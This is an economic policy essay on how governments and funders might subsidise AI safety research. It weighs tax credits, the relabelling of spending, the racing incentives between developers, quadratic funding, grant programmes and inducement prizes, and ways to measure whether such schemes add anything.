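Suppose AI companies claim a 25 percent tax credit on $100 million of safety research. They would have spent $70 million of it anyway, $20 million is spending on other work that they have relabelled as safety research, and only $10 million is new. The government gives up $25 million in tax and gets $10 million of extra research, so each extra dollar of research costs it $2.50.

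The credit may still be a good deal if a dollar of safety research brings the public more than $2.50 in benefits. But a grant programme in which a third of the projects would have found money elsewhere costs only $1.50 per new dollar, plus the cost of choosing the projects. If good researchers are scarce and half of the $10 million in new spending goes on higher pay for people who already do this work, the cost of the credit doubles to $5 per dollar of new work.

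The rules about what counts make a big difference. Here is the same $10 million of new research under four versions of the credit:

| What the 25 percent credit covers | Cost to the government | Cost per new dollar |
|---|---|---|
| Everything companies claim | $25 million | $2.50 |
| Everything except relabelled spending, which auditors reject | $20 million | $2.00 |
| Only claims above last year's $70 million | $7.5 million | $0.75 |
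| Only claims above last year's $70 million, after audits | $2.5 million | $0.25 |

The last two rows assume that companies respond just as strongly when the credit covers only increases in spending. They probably won't if the baseline moves every year. An extra dollar spent this year earns the company 25 cents now but raises next year's baseline, which reduces next year's credit by 25 cents. At a discount rate of 10 percent, the company gains about 2 cents. Fixing the baseline for several years avoids this, but in a fast-growing industry an old baseline soon becomes a poor estimate of what a company would have spent without the credit.

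### Office expenses that became research

Companies don't admit to relabelling, so it is hard to measure. *Notching R&D Investment with Corporate Income Tax Cuts in China* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2021) estimates it from tax records.

China's InnoCom programme cuts a high-tech firm's corporate tax rate to 15 percent if the firm spends a large enough share of its sales on research. Before 2008, the threshold was 5 percent for every firm, and the normal tax rate for domestic firms was 33 percent. A 2008 reform lowered the normal rate to 25 percent and set three thresholds: 6 percent for firms with sales below 50 million yuan, 4 percent for those with sales up to 200 million, and 3 percent for larger firms.

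A firm with sales of 1 billion yuan and a profit of 100 million might spend 25 million on research, or 2.5 percent of sales. If it spent another 5 million, it would reach the 3 percent threshold and save about 10 million in tax. The firm would gain even if the extra research were useless, and would gain about twice as much by relabelling 5 million of other expenses as research instead.

Chen and colleagues first counted how many firms reported each level of research spending. In 2011 firms clustered at 3, 4 and 6 percent, and each size of firm clustered only at its own threshold. Large foreign-owned firms had low tax rates before the reform and began to cluster only after losing them. The economists then fitted a smooth curve to the firms further from the thresholds to estimate what the pattern would have been without the tax cut. In the affected range, the tax cut had raised reported research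 spending by about 25 percent at large firms, 17 percent at medium ones and 10 percent at small ones.

They also found that firms' other administrative expenses, such as travel and office equipment, dropped suddenly at the thresholds where firms began to qualify. Chinese accounts list research under the same heading. At large firms the drop was 0.8 percent of sales, or about a quarter of the research spending a firm needed to qualify.

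This drop alone can't show how much firms relabelled, because different kinds of firms chose to join. The economists fitted a model of firms' choices to the data on large firms and estimated that relabelling accounted for 24.2 percent of reported research on average. The share ranged from about 4 percent at the tenth percentile to 42 percent at the ninetieth, and firms with few promising research opportunities relabelled most. Some of the drop may reflect better bookkeeping, but assuming that a quarter of it was genuine barely changed most of the estimates. The tax cut also increased real research, by about 16 percent at the median firm that responded.

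Chen and colleagues find that an ordinary tax credit stimulates research more cheaply where firms rarely relabel other spending as research, but that a threshold can do better where relabelling is common, because inspectors can concentrate on fewer firms. That advantage would matter less for AI safety, because only a handful of companies build the most advanced models and a government could audit all of them every year.

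### Proposals for a safety tax credit

An AI company could relabel its spending to claim a safety subsidy more easily than a Chinese manufacturer could pass off office costs as research. It would only have to report other research as safety research, and the same people often do both on the same chips. Some work also serves both purposes. An engineer who stops an agent from deleting files makes it safer and easier to sell, and invoices don't show which purpose she had in mind.

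Americans for Responsible Innovation's *AI Security Tax Incentive* (2025) proposes a 25 percent tax credit that would expire after ten years. The advocacy group lists eight qualifying areas, including alignment but also data privacy and how people work with AI. Companies would have to spend more than in the previous year, publish their findings with some room for redaction, and keep a publicly available risk management policy. Axios' *Tech advocates push AI tax incentive in reconciliation* (2025) reports that the group lobbied Republicans to put the credit in that year's budget bill.

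The spending condition is weaker than it sounds. *AI Security Tax Incentives*, in which Haykel explains the proposal, gives the example of a developer that spends $40 million and receives a credit worth 25 percent of the whole sum, or $10 million. If the developer had also spent $40 million the year before, one more dollar would qualify it for the entire $10 million. Like China's threshold, this would tempt companies to relabel spending, and a company whose budget grows every year would meet the condition without trying. Haykel also treats the $10 million as income exempt from tax. At the US corporate rate of 21 percent, that would save the developer only $2.1 million, while a true credit would save it $10 million. Developers that make a loss owe no tax, so Haykel suggests that the credit could be refundable or that they could sell it.

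*Catalytic Regulation* (Arbel, 2026) argues for a safety credit modelled on the US tax credit for orphan drugs, which treat rare diseases. Arbel writes that drug companies already had plenty of money, but the credit changed where they spent the next dollar. He thinks the same could happen at AI companies, and points out that OpenAI promised its safety team 20 percent of its computing power and later gave it 1 to 2 percent. A credit would make such promises less expensive to keep. But the money would go to the company, and the safety team would benefit only if managers gave it more chips.

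Arbel says the most serious objection to his idea is that safety work is hard to tell from other AI research. He replies that companies already invest as much as they want in making models more capable, so it would be irrational for them to risk their reputations on elaborate schemes to divert a modest subsidy. But a company could collect $5 million without diverting anything, by relabelling $20 million of existing work as safety research. The orphan drug credit is also easier to police, because an outsider can count how many people have a disease.

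A narrower credit at a higher rate would probably work better. Suppose a government refunded 80 percent of what developers paid unrelated universities and nonprofits to replicate safety results. If developers claimed for $10 million of this work and would have bought $2 million of it anyway, the government would pay $8 million for $8 million of new research, or $1 per dollar of new research. Claims would be easier to check because payments to outsiders leave invoices, and developers have little commercial reason to buy replications without the credit because replications do little to improve their products.

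Arbel also suggests a tax break for customers who buy certified AI services. *Racing to Safety*, by Eyal-Cohen and Arbel, proposes taking back tax benefits from unsafe developers to fund public safety work. Both ideas depend on evaluators who can judge which systems are safe and can't be paid to change their verdicts. The tax break for customers would also make AI cheaper to use, and would add little safety if most customers already preferred certified systems.

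### When cheaper computing makes AI less safe

A subsidy can do harm even if nobody cheats. Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager (2023), in *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI*, model developers who compete to build a powerful AI system. Each buys computing at a price *r* per unit and uses an amount *x* for safety and an amount *y* for performance. Performance is

*p* = *B* × *y*^(*β*)

and safety is

*s* = *A* × *x*^(*α*) × *p*^(−*θ*)

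*A* and *B* measure how productive the developer is at each task, while *α* and *β* measure how well each task scales with computing. The key quantity is *θ*, which measures how much harder it becomes to make a system safe as its performance rises. Safety *s* is expressed as odds, so if *s* is 9, the developer has a 9 in 10 chance of not causing a disaster.

A developer's chance of winning the race, *q*, equals its share of the total performance. The winner gets a prize worth 1, but only if nobody causes a disaster. If somebody does, everyone suffers a loss of *d*. When any developer can cause the disaster, the chance that nobody does, *σ*, is the product of all the developers' individual chances, and each developer maximises

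*σ* × *q* − (1 − *σ*) × *d* − *r* × (*x* + *y*)

Now suppose computing becomes cheaper and each developer uses *k* times as much for both purposes. Its safety odds change by a factor of

*k*^(*α* − *θβ*)

If *θ* is greater than *α*/*β*, the exponent is negative and safety falls, because the extra performance creates danger faster than the extra safety work removes it. For example, suppose *α* and *β* are both ½ and two developers each start with safety odds of 9, which gives an 81 percent chance of avoiding disaster. If both use four times as much computing, the chance falls to about 75 percent when *θ* is 1.5 and rises to 86 percent when *θ* is 0.5. Developers can change how they divide their computing, but Jensen and colleagues find that when the developers are identical, the same condition determines whether a lower price helps or harms.

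It might seem safer to subsidise only the most careful developer. The model supports this if the subsidy is enormous, because rivals then can't keep up, and the favoured developer can afford to concentrate on safety. (The result assumes that developers want performance only in order to win.) A smaller subsidy can backfire, and whether it does depends partly on what "careful" means:

- *A developer that thinks safety is harder to achieve.* If only the winner's system can cause a disaster, subsidising this developer is better than subsidising its rival, provided their beliefs differ enough. With a small difference, the subsidy often reduces safety. If every developer's system can cause a disaster, even a large difference doesn't guarantee that the careful developer is the better choice.
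- *A developer that fears a disaster more.* If every system can cause a disaster and *θ* is low, it is better to subsidise the rival. At higher values of *θ* the answer depends on the other quantities. The careful developer is more likely to be the right choice if, for instance, safety work is very productive or computing is expensive.

The surprising second case occurs because a reckless developer cuts corners to keep up when its careful rival gets help. If the reckless developer gets the help instead, it feels less pressure to cut corners, and the careful one won't cut many in response.

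Jensen and colleagues solved the model numerically for many combinations of values but didn't prove the general results. Nobody knows the real value of *θ*. The answer also depends on the market in other models. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) finds that the effect of extra resources on risk reverses at a critical number of firms. The Harris School of Public Policy (2026) explains that extra resources may improve safety when there are few competitors.

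A funder could restrict its free computing to safety experiments, but a developer that already spends $100 million on computing for safety could accept $20 million of it and move $20 million of its own to improving performance. University and nonprofit groups aren't competing on performance, so giving them free computing avoids most of this problem.

Even a subsidy that buys real safety work may do little to slow the race between AI companies. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) gives an illustrative scenario in which three competing companies devote 5 percent of their computing to safety and face a 75 percent chance of catastrophe. Forcing all three to devote 25 percent cuts the risk to 53.6 percent, while a common limit on the pace of research cuts it to 4.1 percent. These figures rest on assumptions that nobody can test yet, but a funder shouldn't expect a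 tax credit to replace an agreement to slow down.

### Matching that rewards broad support

Ordinary matched funds treat one gift of $90,000 the same as nine gifts of $10,000. Quadratic funding, which Vitalik Buterin, Zoë Hitzig and Glen Weyl proposed, gives much more to the project with nine supporters. If donors give *g*₁, *g*₂ and so on up to *gₙ*, the project receives

(√*g*₁ + √*g*₂ + … + √*gₙ*)²

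and the matching fund pays the difference between this total and the gifts. The single gift of $90,000 attracts no match. The nine smaller gifts bring the project $810,000, of which the fund pays $720,000.

The formula addresses the problem with the $1 million test suite, which would benefit eleven companies. If each gives about $8,264, the gifts total about $91,000, and the formula raises the project's funding to $1 million. With eleven equal donors, an extra dollar from any of them brings the project $11. Each therefore keeps giving until another dollar of research is worth a dollar to all eleven combined, which is the best amount for the group. The matching fund has to provide the other $909,000. If it runs short and scales down its payments, the companies have less incentive to give.

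In *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI*, Trout (2024) proposes funding safety research through compulsory government insurance. Developers of the largest models would pay a fee for each training run, based on the risk of disasters too big for private insurers. The government would estimate the risk by surveying experts, including the developers, and would pay more for answers that are more common than the respondents predicted. Under certain conditions, this makes honesty the best strategy. The fees would fund projects proposed by developers and research institutions. Developers would contribute to the projects they liked, and the government would top up the contributions using the quadratic funding formula. Since safer methods would lower their fees, developers would have a reason to choose projects that reduce the risk.

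Trout warns that the formula is vulnerable to fake donors and collusion. A company that gives $10,000 under its own name gets no match, but if it gives $1,000 under each of ten names, the project receives $100,000. If the company also runs the project, it has turned $10,000 into $100,000. Real donors can also collude. Suppose two companies each plan to give $100,000 to their favourite project. If each instead splits its money equally between the two projects, both projects receive $200,000, although neither company cares about the other's project.

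Compulsory insurance would make fake donors easier to catch, because the government would already have a list of developers. But the list would be short, and a few companies that deal with each other regularly can easily agree to swap gifts. Trout would reward whistleblowers and heavily fine collusion in the risk survey, and the same penalties could apply to collusion over gifts. The government could also refuse to match gifts to projects that a donor or its partners carry out.

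### Grants that companies help to pay for

Most current subsidies for outside safety researchers are grants. The Alignment Project, led by the UK government's AI Security Institute, is one of the largest. It began in July 2025 with £15 million, and by February 2026 governments, philanthropists and companies had raised the total to £27 million. Its grants run from £50,000 to £1 million. Amazon's cloud business also offered up to £5 million in free computing, according to the UK government's *AI Security Institute launches international coalition to safeguard AI development*.

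The first round drew more than 800 applications from 42 countries, according to the UK AI Security Institute's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*. Applicants first described the problem in at most 500 words. The institute judged whether each proposal was relevant, feasible, original and useful, and whether the team could deliver it. It shortlisted 101 proposals, helped those applicants improve their plans, and funded 60.

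The UK AI Security Institute pays teams monthly in arrears, after they report on agreed milestones (*The Alignment Project Application Guidance*). A team that spends £30,000 a month therefore needs roughly that much in reserve, far less than it would need while working towards a prize. In exceptional cases, the institute may also make one payment in advance.

OpenAI contributed £5.6 million, about a fifth of the total, and Anthropic, Microsoft and Amazon are also backers. The guidance requires a final panel that is independent of the staff who helped applicants with their proposals, but it also lets each funder score applications by its own criteria, so a company could mark down research that might embarrass it. Companies that contribute to such a fund should have no say over individual projects. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio sits on the project's advisory board, and LawZero, a nonprofit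 he founded, received a grant. There may be nothing wrong with this, but a fund should also publish who stepped aside from which decisions.

The UK AI Security Institute promised another funding round for the summer of 2026, but its *The Alignment Project* now says that a similar programme is unlikely this year. Such uncertainty reduces what a grant can achieve, because a university won't hire someone for three years if the money depends on a round that may not happen.

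The AI Safety Fund is smaller and closer to the industry. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI set it up in October 2023 with several philanthropists, and it has a little over $10 million. It supports independent research, including standard ways for outsiders to evaluate advanced models. The Meridian Institute, a separate nonprofit, originally ran the fund. Meridian announced in June 2025 that it was closing, and the companies' industry body, the Frontier Model Forum, has managed the fund since then, according to the forum's *AI Safety Fund*. Researchers who study those companies' models now apply to an organisation the companies finance. Giving an outside panel the final say on grants would restore some independence from the companies at little cost.

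Grant programmes also risk funding research that would have happened anyway. The UK AI Security Institute's *Grants* describes a separate Challenge Fund, which pays up to £200,000 for research that "would not otherwise occur without this funding". The Foresight Institute's *Secure AI Grant* warns companies to be ready to explain why they need a grant. These conditions are sensible, but every applicant will say it needs the money. A funder could ask applicants what they would do without the grant and later check what the rejected ones did, much as economists have done with small-business research grants in the United States.

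## Finding out whether a scheme worked

To measure a scheme's additionality, a funder has to compare what happened with what would have happened without the scheme. Williams gives the example of the Archon XPRIZE, which offered $10 million for sequencing 100 human genomes in ten days at less than $10,000 each. Several firms were already investing in cheaper sequencing, so even a winning entry wouldn't have shown that the prize had any effect. XPRIZE, the foundation that ran it, cancelled the prize in 2013, by which time sequencing a genome already cost less than $10,000.

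For everyone together, the gain from a scheme is

added value − added effort − running costs − value lost elsewhere

Added value is how much more the output is worth than what would have been produced without the scheme, including the benefit of getting the same thing sooner. Added effort includes the losers' work as well as the winners'. Value is lost elsewhere when people drop other work that was worth more than the cost of their time. The prize money isn't included because it only moves from the funder to the winner, though the funder should still ask what else it could have bought.

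### Money attracted per prize dollar

Supporters of prizes often use a simpler measure, the money that teams spend or raise for each dollar of the purse. The Ansari XPRIZE paid $10 million in 2004 for a private spacecraft, and its 26 teams spent more than $100 million, which is more than $10 for each prize dollar. For the $100 million carbon-removal XPRIZE, supporters give a figure of $33, because the companies that took part raised $3.3 billion while it ran.

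The ratio of team spending to prize money is a flawed measure of success because the spending is a cost. If the Ansari teams had reached space for $20 million between them, the prize would have been a greater success, but the ratio would have dropped from 10 to 2. The ratio can also be high for a prize that nobody wins. Teams invested more than $420 million in the Google Lunar XPRIZE, 14 times its $30 million purse, and it expired in 2018 without a winner.

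Even the amount the sponsor spent is open to argument. Kalil notes that a $1 million insurance policy financed the Ansari purse. The teams spent $100 for each dollar of that $1 million, but the ratio is that high only because an insurer had bet that nobody would win.

The figure shrinks quickly once some of the spending comes out. Here is the Ansari total with invented deductions:

| Spending that remains | Amount | Per dollar of purse |
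|---|---|---|
| Everything the teams spent | $100 million | 10 |
| After removing 30 percent that they had planned to spend anyway | $70 million | 7 |
| After removing half of the rest, which repeated other teams' work | $35 million | 3.5 |
| After removing $15 million of effort taken from other useful projects | $20 million | 2 |

Not all duplication is waste, so the third row should leave out only work that added nothing to the chance of success.

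The carbon-removal figure needs an even bigger correction. The $3.3 billion is all the capital that the companies raised, for any purpose, in years when Frontier and hundreds of other buyers were also entering the market. A start-up already about to raise $50 million loses little by entering a contest. If the prize caused 5 percent of the fundraising, it attracted $1.65 per dollar of prize money.

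The driving challenges run by DARPA, the US military's research agency, are harder to dismiss. In 2004 DARPA offered $1 million for a driverless vehicle that could cross 142 miles of desert, and no entrant finished. It doubled the prize for 2005, when five vehicles completed a 132-mile course and Stanford's won. Leading members of the Stanford and Carnegie Mellon teams later started Google's driverless car project, which became Waymo.

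DARPA's $2 million Grand Challenge probably sped up the driverless car industry rather than created it, because Carnegie Mellon had been building driverless vehicles since the 1980s. Suppose the industry is worth $100 billion and the challenge brought it forward by one year. At a discount rate of 5 percent, that year is worth just under $5 billion. The challenge would still be a great bargain, but its value would be about a twentieth of what enthusiasts claim when they credit it with the whole industry.

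### How often sponsors pay out

A funder planning a prize also wants to know how often somebody wins, and how soon. Cuéllar, Dean and colleagues (2024), in *Shaping AI's Impact on Billions of Lives*, list 18 inducement prizes:

| Outcome by late 2024 | Prizes | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Awarded | 12 | Ansari (spaceflight), Netflix (film ratings), DARPA (driving) |
| Partly awarded | 1 | Qualcomm Tricorder (home medical diagnosis), after five years |
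| Closed without an award | 2 | Archon (genomes), Google Lunar |
| Still open | 3 | Carbon removal, which has since had a winner |

The 12 awarded prizes took a median of three years. That figure is too optimistic as a forecast because it leaves out the prizes that nobody won. If the partial award counts as five years and the two failures count as taking longer than any success, the median for the 15 closed prizes is four years.

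The choice of cases matters more. Fifteen of the 18 cases are XPRIZEs, which have large purses and wide publicity. The DARPA entry counts as a success, although nobody won the first race, and the Kaggle entry covers a whole platform of data-science contests. Cuéllar and colleagues call the prizes examples and don't claim they are representative. They also propose 18 AI milestones, with a prize for each, so they had a reason to choose encouraging cases.

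Williams reports that sponsors had awarded all but a handful of the roughly 200 prizes in a 2009 compilation by the consulting firm McKinsey, but this longer list has the same problem, because people are more likely to remember and record a prize that somebody won. The AI safety contests that paid out only a fraction of their advertised prize money are a better guide for a safety funder.

### A century of prizes for farm machinery

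The Royal Agricultural Society of England held a competition for farm machinery almost every year from 1839 to 1939. It announced the eligible kinds of machine and the prizes a year ahead, and its engineers tested the entries, often on working farms. *Inducement Prizes and Innovation* (Brunt, Lerner and Nicholas, 2011) compared 15,032 entries and 1,986 awards with British patent records to see whether inventors patented more in categories with more or larger prizes.

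A simple comparison could mislead, because the society may have offered prizes in fields that were already advancing quickly. But from 1856 to 1872 it followed a fixed three-year rotation. One year's prizes were for tillage and drainage, the next year's for cultivating and harvesting crops, and the third year's for preparing crops for market and feeding cattle. The state of the technology did not affect the rotation, so if patents rose and fell with it, the prizes were probably the cause.

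Brunt and colleagues found no clear effect of the prizes on the number of patents over the whole century. In the rotation years, an extra medal was associated with 8 percent more patents in its category, and a gold medal with 12 to 16 percent more. Doubling the prize money added less than 1 percent. The effect of medals looked larger for more valuable patents, those whose owners later paid £50 to keep them in force, but it weakened when the economists also controlled for prize money.

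Medals probably worked because they helped sell machines. A medal gave buyers a reason to trust a machine, while the prize money averaged only about a third of the price of a single winning machine. A free safety tool has no sales to boost, so a medal would have to help its makers in some other way, such as by getting them jobs or grants.

Prizes could also have drawn inventors away from other machines without producing any more inventions. Brunt and colleagues followed people who entered or patented repeatedly and found no sign that prizes made them switch categories. Patents rose even among inventors who never entered the competitions. In the 2011 version of their paper, Brunt and colleagues concluded that redirected effort couldn't explain the increase. In the version published under the same title (Brunt, Lerner and Nicholas, 2012), they were more cautious and accepted that redirected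 effort explained part of it.

Inventors may also have held back finished ideas until their category came up for a prize, which would make the prizes look more effective than they were. The result for gold medals is based on only 16 medals, all that the society announced in the years covered. Testing was expensive too. By 1878 the trials cost about £2,000 a year, as much as 40 prizes at the average of £50.

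Evidence from elsewhere is mixed. Williams describes a similar study of Japan, which found that prizes raised patenting by about 30 percent. Organisers there had given out 1.2 million prizes by 1911, most of them honorary. Khan (2017), in *Prestige and Profit*, examined several thousand prizes from Britain's Royal Society of Arts, which came to regard its own prize system as futile. Khan adds in *Inventing Prizes* that famous cases can mislead. Louis Daguerre never had a French patent on photography and had lobbied for the money the French government gave him in 1839, yet economists often cite the payment as a successful patent purchase.

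### Do awards draw people into a field?

Retroactive awards may encourage other people to do similar work. Judges at the 1851 Crystal Palace exhibition in London gave prizes to inventions that already existed. Economists later found that American patenting after 1851 grew 40 percent more in the winning technologies than in others at the exhibition, even after allowing for earlier trends and patent quality. A further comparison with technologies described on the front page of *Scientific American* suggests that publicity was an important part of the effect. If so, a safety funder could get some of the benefit by publicising good work without paying for it.

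Modern scientific prizes show a similar pattern. Physics World's *Scientific fields that are awarded prizes see subsequent research boon, finds study* describes an analysis led by Brian Uzzi of Northwestern University. Topics that won prizes produced about 40 percent more papers over the next ten years than matched topics without prizes, retained 55 percent more scientists and gained 37 percent more newcomers.

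Some of the newcomers presumably left other topics, in which case comparing topics exaggerates the gain. Suppose two topics have 100 researchers each, and a prize for work on one draws ten people from the other. The first topic now has 110 researchers and the second has 90, a lead of 22 percent, but the total hasn't changed. A safety prize has achieved something if those ten researchers were previously making models more capable, but if they were working on an equally important safety problem, it has probably just wasted some of their time.

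### Just above and just below the line

Awarding grants by lottery would show their effects most clearly, but few funders want to do that. The US Department of Energy unintentionally came close in the Small Business Innovation Research programme (SBIR), through which American agencies fund research at small firms. Department officials rank the applicants in each competition without knowing how many will be funded, which a separate office decides afterwards. Firms just above and just below the cutoff should therefore be very similar apart from the grant. Comparing them is called a regression discontinuity design.

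*Financing Innovation* (Howell 2017) used this method and found that a first-stage grant roughly doubled a firm's chance of raising venture capital. An earlier version, *Financing Constraints as Barriers to Innovation* (Howell 2014), reported a rise from 10 to 19 percent. The chance that a firm earned any revenue rose from 52 to 63 percent. The grants seem to have helped because firms used them to test prototypes, which showed investors that the technology worked.

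*Analysis of the U.S. Department of Energy's Energy Efficiency & Renewable Energy* (Howell 2019) studies grants of two sizes, using data on more than 4,500 firms that applied between 1995 and 2013. It measures output by counting patents, giving more weight to those that later patents cite. A first-stage grant of up to $150,000 added about 30 points on this measure, and a second-stage grant of up to $1 million added about 20. Per $100,000, that is about 20 points for the small grants and 2 for the large ones. The estimate for the large grants is less reliable because too few firms applied for them to compare those just above and just below the award cutoff. Howell instead compared all winners with all losers, which probably overstates the effect of the large grants.

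Young firms and newcomers benefited most, and each previous SBIR grant reduced the effect on patents by 20 percent. The firms that gain most may also stop applying. According to NBER's *Mechanisms and Impacts of Innovation Policy*, almost 40 percent of first-stage winners didn't seek a second-stage grant, and a disproportionate number of these had found venture capital. A safety funder that keeps supporting the same reliable groups may be getting good work, much of which would have been done without its money.

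Losing applicants' costs can be large. The average competition had 11 applicants for 1.7 grants, and an application could take one or two employees two months. If every application took that long and each employee cost $10,000 a month, the losers would together spend $186,000 to $372,000 competing for $255,000 in grants.

Howell mostly measured signs of private value, such as revenue and investors' interest. She wrote in 2014 that her results weren't direct evidence about the public-good side of research, which is what a safety funder pays for. A funder that copies her method should track whether other people use the work it funds.

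The method also can't measure the work an inducement prize prompts, because the winner and the runner-up both did their work before the award. Comparing them afterwards shows only the later effects of the money and publicity.

### Open calls and narrow ones

*Opening up Military Innovation* (Howell, Rathje and colleagues, 2024) used the same kind of comparison to test how precisely a funder should say what it wants. The US Air Force had long run SBIR competitions on narrow topics, such as a coating to replace silver paint on aircraft. In 2018 it added open competitions, in which firms could propose anything they thought the Air Force might need. Both used the same selection process, in which three evaluators scored each proposal. The main results cover 2,283 firms that applied between 2017 and 2019 and had never won an SBIR award.

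| Chance of | Effect of winning an open call | Effect of winning a narrow call |
|---|---|---|
| A later military contract outside SBIR | +11.4 percentage points | No positive effect |
| Venture capital | +12 points | No positive effect |
| A patent | +8.9 points | No positive effect |
| Another SBIR award | No effect | Increase |

Open calls attracted younger firms with less military business, but that doesn't fully explain the difference. Open calls also helped firms that had previously applied to narrow ones, and winning a narrow call led to more innovation when the call was worded more loosely.

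Anduril, the best-known winner, shows why the comparison group is needed. The company, which makes military drones and software, got its first US government contract through an open call in 2019 and had won at least $756 million in further contracts by the end of 2023. But it was a venture-backed start-up and might well have won government contracts without the open call.

These results support letting applicants for safety grants choose the problem, especially when the funder doesn't know what is possible. They don't support vague winning conditions for a prize, because the Air Force paid for promising proposals, not results. The open calls may also have worked because the military is a very large customer, and few safety funders can offer winners anything like a military contract.

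### Evaluating a $1 million scheme

Suppose a funder has $1 million to spend on methods for catching misbehaviour in AI models. Its experts list 20 problems of similar difficulty and write a test for each that shows whether a method works. The funder could build the evaluation into the scheme:

1. *Register the measures.* Before announcing anything, it deposits the problems, the tests and its measures of success with an outside body. This stops it from choosing whichever measure looks best afterwards.
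2. *Draw lots.* It picks ten problems at random and offers $80,000 for a solution to each. It keeps the other ten secret, because teams that expected a prize next year might put off working on them.
3. *Ask about the alternative.* When teams register, they say what they would otherwise be doing and how much they had already planned to spend on the problem. Winners asked later have a reason to exaggerate the prize's importance.
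4. *Follow the near-winners.* For two years it tracks the winners and the teams that just missed, to see who continues the work and who finds other funding.
5. *Check use after two years.* Whirlpool won a $30 million refrigerator competition on technical merit in 1993, but too few people bought the model for the company to collect the prize. A safety method that passes its test can also go unused.
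6. *Count harms.* Someone independent looks for methods that help attackers, important work that teams abandoned, and experts' time lost to bad entries.

The prizes would cost up to $800,000, which leaves $100,000 for judging and $100,000 for the evaluation.

Suppose that after a year teams have solved five of the ten announced problems, and researchers have solved two of the ten secret ones without any prize. The funder has spent $600,000 ($400,000 on prizes and $200,000 on other costs), or $120,000 per solution. But researchers would have found about two of the five solutions anyway, so the funder has paid $200,000 for each of the three additional ones.

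The cost to everyone is higher still:

| Cost | Amount |
|---|---|
| Work by 30 teams at $40,000 each, minus a quarter that they would have done anyway | $900,000 |
| Judging and evaluation | $200,000 |
| Extra loss because half of the new effort came from other safety work worth twice its cost | $450,000 |
| Total | $1.55 million |

The scheme cost about $517,000 per additional solution. If each is worth $1 million, it was a success. But if after two years people are using only two of the five prize-winning methods and one of the other two, the scheme has added only one useful method, which makes the same spending look much worse.

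All of this could be luck, however. If the prizes had no effect, chance alone would split seven solutions at least as unevenly as five to two about 35 percent of the time. The 95 percent confidence interval for the prizes' effect runs from an 11-percentage-point fall in the chance of a solution to a 60-point rise. Even if prizes raise that chance from 20 to 50 percent, an experiment of this size has only about a 13 percent chance of producing a statistically significant result. To have an 80 percent chance of a significant result, the funder would need about 45 problems in each group and $3.6 million in prize money. For comparison, $1 million would have paid for only six of the first-stage grants that Howell studied.

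Rare harms are even harder to detect in small samples. If each team has a 2 percent chance of producing something dangerous, the chance that none of the 30 teams does so is 55 percent. Finding no harm would therefore be weak evidence that the scheme is safe to expand.

The funder can learn more about who enters, because it can experiment on many potential entrants at little expense. For example, it could send personal invitations to a random 200 of 400 suitable research groups. If invitations raise the share that enters from 5 to 12 percent, the funder has about a 70 percent chance of detecting the difference. This would show whether recruiting is worthwhile, but not whether the prize produces good work.

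A funder could also randomise the size of the prize. Williams describes an experiment in which more than 500 programmers on TopCoder spent ten days on a problem from NASA, with some groups competing for $1,000 and others for a non-cash prize. The cash nearly doubled performance and had the largest effect on the most skilled programmers. A funder could run similar trials on small tasks before committing most of its money, though ten days of programming may not be much like a year of safety research.

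A funder that offers a single $1 million prize cannot randomise, but it can choose several similar problems beforehand, track progress on them, and report how its conclusion changes with different assumptions about what would have happened without the prize. Berndt and colleagues varied their assumptions in this way for a proposed malaria vaccine commitment, as Williams recounts. They estimated a cost of about $23 per year of healthy life if the commitment brought both the vaccine and its use in poor countries forward by ten years. The cost stayed below $100 if the commitment brought the vaccine forward by only one year and its use by two. A conclusion that holds across such a wide range of assumptions is more convincing than a precise estimate based on one guess.

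Several funders could also agree to use the same tests and measures and pool their results. Pooling four schemes like the one above would give about a three-in-four chance of detecting an increase from 20 to 50 percent, as long as each funder published its results even when its prizes seemed to fail.
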